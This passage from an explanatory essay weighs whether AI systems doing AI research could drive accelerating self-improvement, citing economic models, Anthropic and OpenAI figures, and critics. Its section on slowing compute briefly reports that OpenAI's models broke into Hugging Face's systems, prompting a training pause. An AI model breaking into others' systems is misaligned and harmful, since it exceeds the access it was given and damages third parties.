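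The conclusion depends on inputs that nobody knows well, and plausible changes to them can reverse it. With the sixfold yearly saving in compute that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, the threshold falls from 15% to 9.4%, just above the 9%. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold saving, it falls to 7.3%, and the condition is met. But the 9% is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from a survey of staff about their own productivity, and labour is only part of research. If people account for a third of the effort, as one estimate of training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point. That would not meet the condition even with the tenfold saving.

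In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists say the most uncertain link in the chain is how AI capability affects research. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop may also work for a while and then stall. Suppose a piece of research consists of two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further gains in that step save almost nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports something similar at Anthropic, where human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

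### What the companies report

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts under close direction. None of it is fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents run on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time.

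According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. More importantly, the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's later review put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a margin of error that includes two, so AI seems to be adding less to research effort than the jump from 1% to 26% might suggest.

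OpenAI's figures are self-reported too. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. That is $150,000 over 250 working days, as much as many engineers earn. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure effort that depends on compute. A company that replaces researchers with AI agents needs chips to run them, so a chip shortage would limit its research labor as well as its training runs.

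Critics ask what all this effort has produced. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the agents are improving faster on test problems than on the work needed for AI to improve itself. Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, objects that Anthropic has shown only faster coding, under human control, and that artificial general intelligence will require new ideas. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration.

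Flat results on a few internal tasks don't rule out a feedback loop that is still getting stronger. It is also unsafe to assume that a trend will continue because it hasn't flattened yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one future in which the trend stalls because of S-curves or shortages of energy and chips. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but shortages of power or chips can begin without progress slowing first.

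### If compute growth slows

Companies and governments can also choose to reduce effort. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In a joint statement published by Clark, signatories including several heads of AI companies say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A two-week pause removes about 4% of a year's training, too little to show on a chart of progress. A pause of a year or more could flatten the curve, but an S-curve fitted to the result would reflect a political decision and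 reveal nothing about the technology's limits. Such a pause would also be the first good test of how much AI progress depends on effort.

Suppose instead that money sets the limit, and that spending on compute grows only as fast as the economy, at 5% a year. Chips would still give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so compute would grow by a factor of about 1.37 a year instead of four. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then keep doubling, but only about every 31 months.

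The outcome would be worse if new algorithms help only at larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality A. If compute stops growing at 100, capability can't rise above 10,000, however much algorithms improve. If compute kept growing by a factor of 1.37 a year, that limit would rise by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

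If AI systems have taken over the research by then and λ/β is above 1 with compute held fixed, progress would speed up even though spending had stalled. If the ratio is just below 1, progress would surge for perhaps a year or two, which might look like runaway growth at first, and then slow.

Measurements could separate some of these predictions fairly soon. Two years after the change, the time horizon would have grown about 11-fold on the old seven-month trend, but only 1.7-fold on the 31-month trend. The delay before algorithmic progress slows could raise the second figure to about 3. With a self-sustaining loop, growth would be at least as fast as on the old trend. The three- to fourfold gap between 3 and 11 is about as large as METR's margin of error for a single model, so telling these outcomes apart would take several models, and longer tasks than METR has now.
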